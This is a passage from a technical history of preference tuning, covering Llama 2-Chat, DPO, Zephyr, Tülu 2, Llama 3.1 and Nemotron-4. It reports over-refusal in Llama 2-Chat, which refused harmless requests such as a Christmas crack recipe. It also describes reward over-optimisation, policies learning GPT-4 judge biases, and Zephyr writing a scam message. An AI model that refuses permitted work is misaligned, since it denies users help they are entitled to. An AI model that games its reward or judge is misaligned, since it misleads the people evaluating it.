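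The margin raised the helpfulness model's accuracy only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0% overall and from 79.1% to 80.4% on "significantly better" pairs. A margin three times as large raised accuracy on those pairs to 80.7% but did slightly worse on close ones. Margins also pushed scores towards the extremes, which concerned the researchers because PPO can be sensitive to the reward distribution.

The safety reward model gained more from an extra loss term that trained it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. This term raised the share of unsafe responses it identified in the test set from 73.0% to 90.4%. The model's training data included Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and about 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness data helped it choose between two safe responses.

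The researchers held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. The table gives each final reward model's accuracy on its own kind of data.

| Annotator's rating | Helpfulness model (%) | Safety model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| All pairs | 63.2 | 64.5 |

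The overall figures are lower than the roughly 70% that InstructGPT's reward model scored, but the test sets are different and Meta's contained many near-ties. On the same tests GPT-4, which the researchers simply asked to pick the better response, scored 58.6% for helpfulness and 58.1% for safety. Accuracy rose with the size of the reward model and with each week's data, and it had not levelled off by the end of collection.

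### Combining the two scores

The policy needs a single reward for each response. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, with safety score $R_s$ and helpfulness score $R_h$ between 0 and 1, Meta used the rule

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The rule uses either the safety score or the helpfulness score, never an average of the two. In one example from the paper, a response explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt carries a safety tag, the combined score is 0.21. Without the tag it is 0.98, because 0.21 is just above the 0.15 threshold. The combined score can therefore depend heavily on the tag. At that threshold, 89% of the responses that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only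 55% of all the unsafe ones.

Before running PPO, the researchers standardized the combined scores and subtracted a KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01 or 0.005 depending on model size.

### Rejection sampling

For most of the project, Meta used rejection sampling instead of PPO. The current policy generated $K$ responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta kept the highest-scoring one. Meta then fine-tuned a model on the selected responses with the ordinary SFT loss.

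The method works because a policy's responses to the same prompt vary in quality. If a good response is one whose reward is in the top tenth of what the policy produces for that prompt, a single sample is good 10% of the time, but the best of $K$ samples is good with probability $1 - 0.9^K$, which is 65% for 10 samples and 96% for 30. Fine-tuning on the best samples makes such responses more likely on the first attempt. Touvron and colleagues estimated the possible gain as the gap between the highest and the median reward among a prompt's samples, which kept widening as they drew more samples, up to 100. However, the reward model measures this gain, and choosing the highest of many scores also favours responses that the model scores too highly.

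In the online version of his *RLHF Book*, Lambert traces the name "rejection sampling" to computational statistics. When statisticians cannot sample directly from a complicated distribution, they may sample from a simpler one and keep only the samples that pass a test. For language models, the current policy generates the samples and the reward model serves as the test. He adds that the method has no canonical implementation, so recipes that share the name can differ in detail. In the book's *Lecture 2*, he describes SFT, a reward model and rejection sampling as the simplest complete path from a pretrained model to a preference-tuned one.

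Touvron and colleagues distinguish rejection sampling from PPO by breadth and depth. Rejection sampling draws many responses per prompt, all from the same fixed policy. PPO draws one, but the policy has usually just been updated, so each batch builds on the last. PPO also lowers the probability of poor responses, while rejection sampling discards them. The difference between the two methods shrinks when developers repeat rejection sampling with newer policies, as Meta did.

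### Five versions

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, each starting from the base model. For each version, annotators compared responses from the latest models, the researchers retrained the reward models on all the data collected so far, and the latest policy generated new samples for fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues do not report which of the 14 weekly batches went into which version.

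The Llama 2 researchers collected new comparisons before each version to keep the reward models accurate on the latest policy's responses. Annotators compared the new version with the previous one, so the researchers could also spot regressions without extra annotation. To check for over-optimisation, they scored the policies with a separate reward model trained on varied public datasets. They never saw its scores diverge from those of the reward models used in training, and they suggest that the repeated updates may be the reason. The evidence is indirect, since the paper reports no run in which a policy kept training against an early reward model.

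Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the large model's highest-scoring responses, which passed on some of its ability but trained them on off-policy data. Touvron and colleagues left analysis of the effects of this approach for later work.

Up to RLHF-V3, each version trained only on samples from the one before. RLHF-V3 was better overall than its predecessors but worse at writing rhyming lines of poetry. For later versions, the team added the best samples from all earlier ones. They report that this fixed the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

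The policy also tended to stop following standing instructions, such as a request to act as a particular person, after a few turns. After RLHF-V3, the team addressed this with a technique called Ghost Attention. They attached the instruction to every user message, sampled responses, then removed the instruction from all but the first message and fine-tuned on the result. In a test that assigned public figures and hobbies, the model without this training referred to the assigned attribute correctly 10% of the time by the fourth turn and never by the sixth. The model with this training was correct every time up to the twentieth turn, where the test ended.

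Meta used only rejection sampling through RLHF-V4, then ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) summarises the recipe as rejection sampling followed by PPO in each round, which overstates how much of it used PPO. A PPO run took 200 to 400 iterations, or roughly 18 to 37 hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. In *Llama 2*, a July 2023 post in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert read Meta's charts as showing a small additional gain from PPO. Because PPO came last and started from an already improved model, that gain doesn't show which algorithm is better.

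### Human evaluation

Raters compared Llama 2-Chat with other assistants on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each prompt. The comparison with ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo) used 1,917 single-turn and 2,256 multi-turn prompts. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of these comparisons, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. Touvron and colleagues reported 95% confidence intervals of between 1% and 2%.

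Those intervals cover only sampling error, and the choice of system prompt mattered more. The researchers had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, which asked for helpful, safe and respectful answers. When they removed it, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose from 36% to 44%. Raters also agreed least when comparing closely matched models such as these two. The researchers acknowledge that the prompts left out coding and reasoning (although one example in an appendix is a percentage problem), and coding was the base model's weak point. The result supports the claim that Llama 2-Chat was about as good as ChatGPT at general conversation in mid-2023, but not a broader claim.

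Excluding ties, the final version of Llama 2-Chat beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 and about 53% of those judged by human raters.

### Safety and over-refusal

Safety training began with a few thousand demonstrations of safe responses to adversarial prompts, then moved to comparisons and the safety reward model. The team also used context distillation, in which the model answers a prompt with an added instruction to be safe and is then trained to give that answer to the prompt alone. The team kept these answers only when the safety reward model scored them above the originals, because the added instruction sometimes made good answers vague. An early supervised version wrote a scam email asking for $10,000 when told to, while RLHF-V5 refused.

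For the main safety test, raters judged responses to 1,351 single-turn and 623 multi-turn adversarial prompts. Llama 2-Chat violated the content standards about as often as, or less often than, the other open and closed models. It did relatively worse on unqualified advice, partly because it sometimes left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Touvron and colleagues warn that the standards probably favoured their own model. On ToxiGen, an automatic test of toxic text about minority groups, the 70-billion-parameter base model produced toxic output 24.6% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the chat model.

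The safety data also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The researchers trained six models on the same set of about 900,000 helpfulness examples, plus between 0% and 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. As the share of safety data grew, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level. False refusals rose from 0.006% (one case) to 0.05% (eight cases) on ordinary helpfulness prompts, and from 15% to 27% on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous. One model refused to give a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and warned about crack cocaine. It also refused to help with a "bomb drink" for a party.

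This did not show in the average helpfulness score because borderline prompts are uncommon in ordinary use. The combined reward may also have contributed. It ignores the helpfulness score on any prompt with a safety tag, so a needless refusal there can still get a high reward if the safety model scores it highly. Touvron and colleagues acknowledge that their safety tuning sometimes went too far.

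### The cost of comparisons and what stayed closed

Touvron and colleagues do not say what the comparisons cost. In 2024 Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Meta had likely spent "$10-20 million plus on preference data". He was discussing the later Llama 3.1 and inferred the figure from Llama 2's numbers and from rumours, so it is a rough estimate for Meta's work in this period rather than a price for Llama 2-Chat. In a July 2023 post, he had given about $25 million in one passage and $20 million in another, which he corrected to at least $8 million, or about $5.60 for each of the 1.4 million comparisons. Most academic groups could not have afforded even $8 million.

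Meta released the weights of the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models in both base and chat versions. It held back the 34-billion-parameter model because it had not had enough time to red-team it. The licence allowed commercial use except for products with 700 million or more monthly users, which was one reason Lambert did not count Llama 2 as open source. He also found no sign of the reward models or the preference data in the release. Other developers could fine-tune Llama 2-Chat further, but they would have needed their own preference comparisons to repeat even one of its rounds.

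## Zephyr and Tülu 2 (2023): AI preference labels and no separate reward model

Most groups working on open models in 2023 could not pay for human comparisons on Meta's scale. Instead, they began by fine-tuning base models to imitate the outputs of OpenAI's models, which already reflected a great deal of human feedback. Later in the year, some groups also trained on preference labels from GPT-4 using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Zephyr, from Hugging Face, and Tülu 2, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, combined imitation with DPO.

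### Imitation models

Stanford researchers released *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) in March 2023. They started from 175 instructions with human-written answers and prompted text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, to produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's predecessor to Llama 2, in three hours for less than $100. In a blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89 times, although the judges were five of the students who had built Alpaca.

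Vicuna followed at the end of the month. Its developers fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the site ShareGPT. They did not release the exact dataset, so later groups used a reproduction.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that imitating ChatGPT improved such models' style and ability to follow instructions, but that they still fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing these weaknesses.

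OpenAI's terms of use at the time prohibited using text-davinci-003 to develop competing models. Taori and colleagues gave this as one reason for limiting Alpaca to academic research, along with LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the lack of adequate safety measures. Zephyr and Tülu 2 also relied heavily on text from OpenAI's models, so anyone building a product on them had to consider a similar restriction.

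### Deriving DPO

InstructGPT and Llama 2-Chat first fitted a reward model to preference data, then trained a policy to score well on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a policy can learn directly from the preference pairs. The derivation starts from the usual KL-penalised objective and has four steps.

**1. Write down the optimal policy.** This is again the reference model reweighted by reward, now with a factor $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one:

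$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible response.

**2. Rewrite the reward as a log-ratio.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The reward of a response is now β times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

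**3. Substitute this into the Bradley–Terry model.** That model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the terms containing $Z(x)$ cancel:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

**4. Turn the probability into a loss.** Put the policy in training, $\pi$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and minimise the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the labels:

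$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward, so training the policy also fits an implicit reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this substitution does not restrict which Bradley–Terry preferences the reward model can represent.

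In a pair where the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected one −3, the policy is about 7 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen response and about one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and their gap of 0.5 gives a preference probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

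With β = 0.5, the same log-ratios would give a probability of 0.92 and a loss of 0.08, so further training would change the policy little. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model, as it does in PPO.

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is weighted by how wrong the implicit reward is. In the example the weight is 0.38, and it would be 0.62 if the two log-ratios were swapped. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

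The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. Values of −1 and −6 therefore give the same loss as +2 and −3, even though in the first case the policy has become less likely to write the chosen response.

DPO also enforces the KL constraint less directly than PPO, which applies a KL penalty to responses the policy has just generated. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO's constraint is implicit in its use of the reference model. The loss compares the policy with the reference model only on responses in the dataset, so it does not directly show when the policy starts to write something quite different.

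The source of the pairs therefore matters. Rafailov and colleagues' standard procedure is to sample both responses from the reference model. When that is impossible, they first fine-tune a reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. Their experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Two of the three tasks used human labels, and DPO matched or beat PPO on both.

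### UltraFeedback

Preference pairs were still scarce outside the large companies. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) produced them without human labellers. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two collections of model-generated instructions. Most of the rest came from FLAN, the collection of language-processing tasks that OpenAI had compared with InstructGPT's data. The researchers also included all the questions in TruthfulQA.

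The responses came from a pool of 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to Llama 2-Chat, Vicuna, Alpaca and the much weaker Pythia. Four models, picked at random, answered each prompt. The pool included some models in several sizes so that the same writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. Otherwise, a model trained on the labels might have learned to favour one family's style. The researchers also varied the system prompt, for example to emphasise honesty.

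GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues gave it a written description of what each score meant, showed it all four responses at once to keep the scoring consistent, and required a reason for every score. In a separate step, GPT-4 wrote a critique of each response with suggestions for improving it.

AI labels and DPO are independent choices. Cui and colleagues used the AI scores to train a conventional reward model and then ran PPO against it, while Rafailov and colleagues had applied DPO to human labels.

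### Two recipes

Zephyr came out in October 2023 and Tülu 2 a month later. Tülu 2's developers copied Zephyr's DPO settings, so the recipes differ mainly in the base model and the supervised data.

| | Zephyr | Tülu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B |
| SFT data | About 200,000 dialogues | 326,154 examples |
| SFT epochs | 1 | 2 |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback, about 64,000 prompts | Filtered UltraFeedback |
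| β | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DPO epochs | 3 | 3 |

Zephyr's supervised data came from UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first trained on the full set, but the resulting model made capitalisation errors and opened answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They corrected the capitalisation in the data and filtered it to about 200,000 dialogues. They made one preference pair per prompt from UltraFeedback, using the response with the highest average score as the chosen response and one of the other three, picked at random, as the rejected response. They didn't always reject the worst response because they wanted more varied and difficult pairs.

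Tülu 2's mixture, described in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), was broader. It included 114,046 ShareGPT conversations, 100,000 examples from FLAN, and smaller sets for code, science and general instructions. Roughly two-thirds of the examples contained text from OpenAI's models. The mixture also had some human-written material, including 7,708 conversations from the volunteer project Open Assistant and 140 examples that taught the model to correctly name itself and its developers.

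### What DPO added to Zephyr

Both teams relied on two tests judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of text-davinci-003, and the score is how often the model wins.

Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in four ways to find out which stages were necessary. The last row of the table shows the released model, which was trained for three epochs of DPO instead of one.

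| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then SFT on the top-scored UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6 |

Without SFT, the model did badly partly because it never learned the chat format, although it did learn something from the preference pairs about which answers were better. It could answer a riddle about overtaking someone in a race, but then kept printing the markers that separate the speakers' turns instead of stopping.

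Imitating the top-scored responses lowered both scores, while DPO on the same data raised them. This suggests that the rejected responses contained useful information, although each row is a single training run. The gain from one epoch of DPO was uneven, and on AlpacaEval it was 0.4 points, well within the reported error of about 1.2.

After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked every training pair correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its benchmark scores kept improving with further epochs. When the researchers had trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, however, longer DPO training made the results worse.

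Zephyr beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on MT-Bench, 7.34 to 6.86, after only two to four hours of training on 16 GPUs. It was much weaker than the leading closed models in mathematics and coding. Tunstall and colleagues had aimed only for helpfulness, so it could comply with harmful requests. When asked for a scam text message, Zephyr wrote one that promised an iPhone in return for bank details, then added a disclaimer that it was for educational purposes.

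### Tülu 2 at 70 billion parameters

Tülu 2's 70-billion-parameter version was the largest DPO-trained model publicly released at the time. Training it took about seven days on a 512-core TPU system. Ivison and colleagues were surprised that the settings from a 7-billion-parameter model worked at ten times the size. The table shows scores before and after DPO.

| Benchmark | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
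| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| TydiQA (several languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |

DPO greatly raised the models' scores from the GPT-4 judge and left their knowledge and mathematics scores roughly unchanged. The exception was TydiQA, where the largest model lost 17.8 points, which lowered its average over seven benchmarks from 73.8 to 72.1 despite the gain on AlpacaEval. Supervised fine-tuning had already left the model 9 points below the Llama 2 base model on TydiQA. Ivison and colleagues blamed the mostly English training data and expected that adding other languages at both stages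 would help. The loss resembles InstructGPT's alignment tax, which also affected abilities that the training prompts rarely exercised.

Tülu 2's answers also got longer after DPO, with average length on AlpacaEval rising by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B. Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those from the 7B Tülu 2 after DPO.

Tülu 2 can also be compared with Llama 2-Chat, which Meta trained from the same base models. At 7 billion parameters, the two tied on MT-Bench at 6.27. At 70 billion, Tülu 2 led by 7.89 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, and the two were within a point of each other on AlpacaEval. A recipe without newly collected human comparisons could therefore compete with one that used more than a million, at least on benchmarks scored by GPT-4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference stage, because the supervised data also differed.

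Zephyr scored about a point higher on MT-Bench than the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2, although the two used nearly the same preference data and the same DPO settings. The difference must come mostly from Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, and its supervised data. These factors also affect harmful output. On ToxiGen, Ivison and colleagues found that Zephyr produced toxic output 64% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after DPO.

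### What they kept and what they dropped

Both recipes kept InstructGPT's supervised stage, its pairwise preferences, the Bradley–Terry model and a fixed reference model. They dropped four other parts.

- **Human preference labels.** GPT-4 supplied the scores. People's judgements entered only indirectly, through the training of GPT-4 and the instructions that Cui and colleagues wrote for it.
- **The separate reward model.** The policy's own log-ratios took its place. Without PPO there was no value function to train either, so training needed two networks instead of four, and only one of them changed.
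- **Sampling during training.** The responses were on disk before DPO began, which removed the slowest and most delicate part of the software.
- **Repeated rounds.** Each model made one pass through the pipeline, with no new labels for the responses it had learned to write.

Dropping the last two had a drawback that the benchmarks might not reveal. The pairs came from 17 other models, so neither team followed Rafailov and colleagues, who sampled responses from the reference model or first fine-tuned it on the preferred responses. If DPO introduced a new flaw in a policy's responses, no later comparisons would correct it, whereas Meta had collected fresh comparisons for this purpose. Rafailov and colleagues did not settle how over-optimisation would appear in DPO, but wondered whether a slight decline in performance late in one of their runs was an example.

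Later developers treated DPO as one stage among several. The Allen Institute's *Tulu 3* (2024) kept it between supervised fine-tuning and a final stage of reinforcement learning. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, writes that reinforcement learning methods "continue to win out" even though the alternatives are simpler.

### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

These models may have learned GPT-4's preferences rather than people's. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that language models can be biased by an answer's position, length and style. People's careless mistakes vary from label to label and partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a bias in GPT-4 can recur throughout the data, and the policy can learn it. GPT-4 also judged the results, so learning its biases would raise the policy's score. Tunstall and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is its use of GPT-4 as an evaluator,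 because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong.

The case for using GPT-4's labels is that it agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Cui and colleagues asked three students to judge 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average and with the students' majority verdict 68.6% of the time, while pairs of students agreed between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback also predicted human choices in four older datasets with 66.8% accuracy on average, better than the open reward models it was compared with. The labels therefore capture much of what people want from an answer.

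Judges can agree on average and still differ consistently. In a check on 266 pairs, GPT-4 and the students gave Cui and colleagues' PPO model similar overall win rates, 67.3% and 64.3%. On the UltraChat prompts alone, GPT-4 gave it 61.0% and the students gave it 46.3%, while on Evol-Instruct the students gave it the higher win rate. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until the researchers told it to consider conciseness.

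The defence justifies using GPT-4's labels as a cheap substitute for human ones in general conversation, but it supports the benchmark results much less well. Zephyr won 90.6% of its AlpacaEval comparisons when its own team tested it and 86.3% when Ivison and colleagues tested it with a fixed version of GPT-4 as the judge. That gap is nearly as large as the whole gain from DPO. The largest Tülu 2 model beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, 95.1% to 91.2%, but solved 71.5% of the GSM8k problems, compared with GPT-4's 95.0%.

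## Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 340B (2024): repeated rounds on synthetic data

Zephyr and Tülu 2 each went through the pipeline once, using preference pairs collected before training began. In mid-2024, two much larger projects also used DPO but repeated the process over several rounds, with each improved model helping to produce the data for the next. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B in June, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in July in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Both companies used models to write nearly all the example responses, whereas OpenAI had hired contractors to write them for InstructGPT. Meta still paid people to compare responses, while Nvidia used a reward model for most comparisons.

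The base models had also improved. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, with almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2, so Llama 3.1's lead over Llama 2-Chat can't be attributed to post-training alone.

### One round of Llama 3.1

Each round began with annotators holding conversations with the models. At every turn, they compared two responses, each from a different model, according to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta used several models trained on different data mixes, so that some were stronger at code, for example. As with Llama 2-Chat, annotators rated the strength of each preference on four levels. For some prompts, they now also improved the winning response by editing it or telling the model what to fix, which produced a ranking of three responses.

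Meta then trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, leaving out pairs that annotators had rated as close. It dropped Llama 2's margin term because the term helped less as the data grew.

Meta then used rejection sampling. The best chat model from the previous round typically wrote 10 to 30 responses to each of the annotators' prompts, and Meta kept the one that the reward model scored highest. For some skills, it sampled from whichever checkpoint was best at that skill. Meta then fine-tuned the base model on the selected responses, other synthetic data and a little human-written material.

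The round ended with DPO. Meta trained mainly on the newest comparisons because their responses came from recent models and were closer to what the policy itself would generate.

Llama 3.1 used its reward model only to filter data, as Lambert and Timbers point out. InstructGPT's policy was trained on a score for every response, so it could gradually drift towards whatever the reward model overrated. In Llama 3.1, an error in the reward model could affect the policy only through the choice among a few dozen samples, and people labeled the data for DPO.

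Meta ran six rounds of post-training on Llama 3.1. Each round fine-tuned the base model again rather than the previous round's chat model, so most of the progress carried over through the data. Better models wrote better samples, and Meta gave annotators more complex prompts as the models improved. Touvron and colleagues had also trained Llama 2-Chat in rounds, but they added PPO at the end, which Meta left out for Llama 3.1. Meta did not publish scores for each round, so it is unclear how much the later rounds helped.

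### Why Meta paid for preferences

Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 2 and Llama 3, explained the reasoning in a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. At the start of Llama 2, he had an annotation budget of millions of dollars and planned to spend much of it on another 100,000 demonstrations. Within a few weeks, the model's answers were usually better than the annotators'.

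Scialom compares the annotators to doctors making diagnoses. Most diagnoses are good but a few are bad, and a model trained to imitate them learns the bad ones too. But a doctor who sees two diagnoses can easily say which is better, and training on those choices makes the bad ones rarer. Scialom also repeats the Llama 2 paper's argument that people can judge responses they could not have written.

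A new base model still needs some supervised fine-tuning before people can usefully compare its responses. For Llama 3, Meta generated the first fine-tuning examples with Llama 2-Chat, because Scialom expected human answers to be worse. He says Llama 3's post-training data contained almost no human-written answers. One exception was the multilingual data, where linguists and native speakers supplied 2.4% of the examples.

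When interviewers asked Scialom how much of the improvement he attributed to preference data rather than demonstrations, and how he prioritised the two, he replied "100% to RLHF". In Interconnects, Lambert presents this as a slightly different claim, about how Scialom would spend his data budget. Neither version is an experimental result. The two contributions are hard to separate because a reward model trained on preferences selected many of Llama 3's supervised examples.

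Scialom was less certain about code. When both responses contain a broken program, choosing the better one teaches the model little. He saw the editing step as a way to supply a correct answer in such cases.

### The data mix

Meta published the proportions of its data but not the total number of comparisons.

| Category | Comparisons (%) | SFT examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General English | 82.0 | 52.7 |
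| Code | 6.9 | 14.9 |
| Reasoning and tools | 5.9 | 21.2 |
| Multilingual | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Exam-like questions | – | 8.1 |
| Long context | – | 0.1 |

Most of the human comparisons covered general conversation, where quality is largely a matter of judgement. Code, reasoning and tool use made up a much larger share of the SFT data than of the comparisons, and Meta could often check answers in these areas by running a program or comparing them with a known solution.

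These checks mattered for the largest model. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved considerably when trained on data from a larger model, but the 405-billion-parameter model gained nothing from its own code answers and sometimes got worse. Meta therefore checked its programs with a parser, a style checker and unit tests that the model had also written. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again, and Meta kept only the dialogues that finally passed. About 20% of the solutions were initially wrong but later corrected. This procedure produced roughly a million dialogues, out of more than 2.7 million synthetic code examples. These results suggest that a model's own output is useful training data mainly when something other than the model helps correct or select it.

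For the rest of the data, Meta kept an example if its reward-model score was in the top quarter or if a Llama 3 model prompted to grade its quality gave it full marks. The two measures often disagreed. Meta also used simple rules to deal with overused emojis and apologies.

When Meta kept only code examples that a Llama judge rated perfect for both correctness and style, benchmark scores fell, because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of hard prompts. Meta restored the balance by revising responses to the hardest problems until they passed the filter.

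### A modified DPO and a simple loop

One of Meta's two changes to the DPO loss was to exclude formatting tokens, which mark who is speaking and where a message ends. Both responses in a pair contain these tokens, so ordinary DPO pushes the probability of the same token both up and down. Meta suspected that this conflict made models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

It also added a term that rewards the policy for keeping the chosen response likely:

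$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2 \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

DPO alone gives the same loss for chosen and rejected log-ratios of −1 and −6 as for +2 and −3, because both pairs differ by 5. With the added term, the loss is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 higher in the first case (or less, if the term is averaged over tokens), because the chosen response's log-probability is 3 lower. Meta kept β at 0.1, as Zephyr and Tülu 2 had.

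At the reward-model, SFT and DPO stages, Meta averaged the weights of models from experiments with different data or settings. The average is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than any one of them.

Meta said it chose this loop because it considered reinforcement learning algorithms less stable and harder to scale than SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. It had tried PPO, but reported that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Meta published no figures for this comparison. A member of the Llama 3 team, whom Lambert quotes in Interconnects, added that the simple loop was easy to reproduce and let separate groups work on coding or mathematics and feed their data into the same process.

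### Nemotron-4: 20,000 human examples

Nvidia used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples, according to its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). Half were for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other half formed HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset about 140 times smaller than Meta's collection of comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Models generated more than 98% of the data for SFT and preference training.

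The first generator was Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral. Nvidia prompted it for lists of topics, then for questions and writing tasks on each topic, then for more detailed versions of those tasks. Nvidia also had a model write three-turn dialogues by playing both the user and the assistant, and discarded the dialogues that its reward model scored poorly. Mixtral's answers got higher helpfulness scores on the synthetic prompts than on real ones, which suggested that the synthetic prompts were easier, so Nvidia added prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

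Nvidia then repeated the process with better generators. It trained an early checkpoint of its own base model on Mixtral's data, and the resulting assistant, which surpassed Mixtral's, generated the data for the next checkpoint. Nvidia concluded that a student model can surpass its teacher. However, even the first checkpoint was a stronger base model than Mixtral's, and pretraining was still under way, so the improvement came partly from the base models. The result therefore does not show that a model can keep improving on its own data alone.

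Nvidia chose Mixtral partly for its permissive licence. OpenAI's terms had restricted earlier models that relied on GPT outputs, and Meta had also restricted the use of Llama's outputs. With Llama 3.1, Meta announced that developers could use those outputs to improve other models "for the first time". The software developer Simon Willison, who quotes the announcement on his blog, says researchers had mostly ignored the restriction.

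### A reward model with five scores

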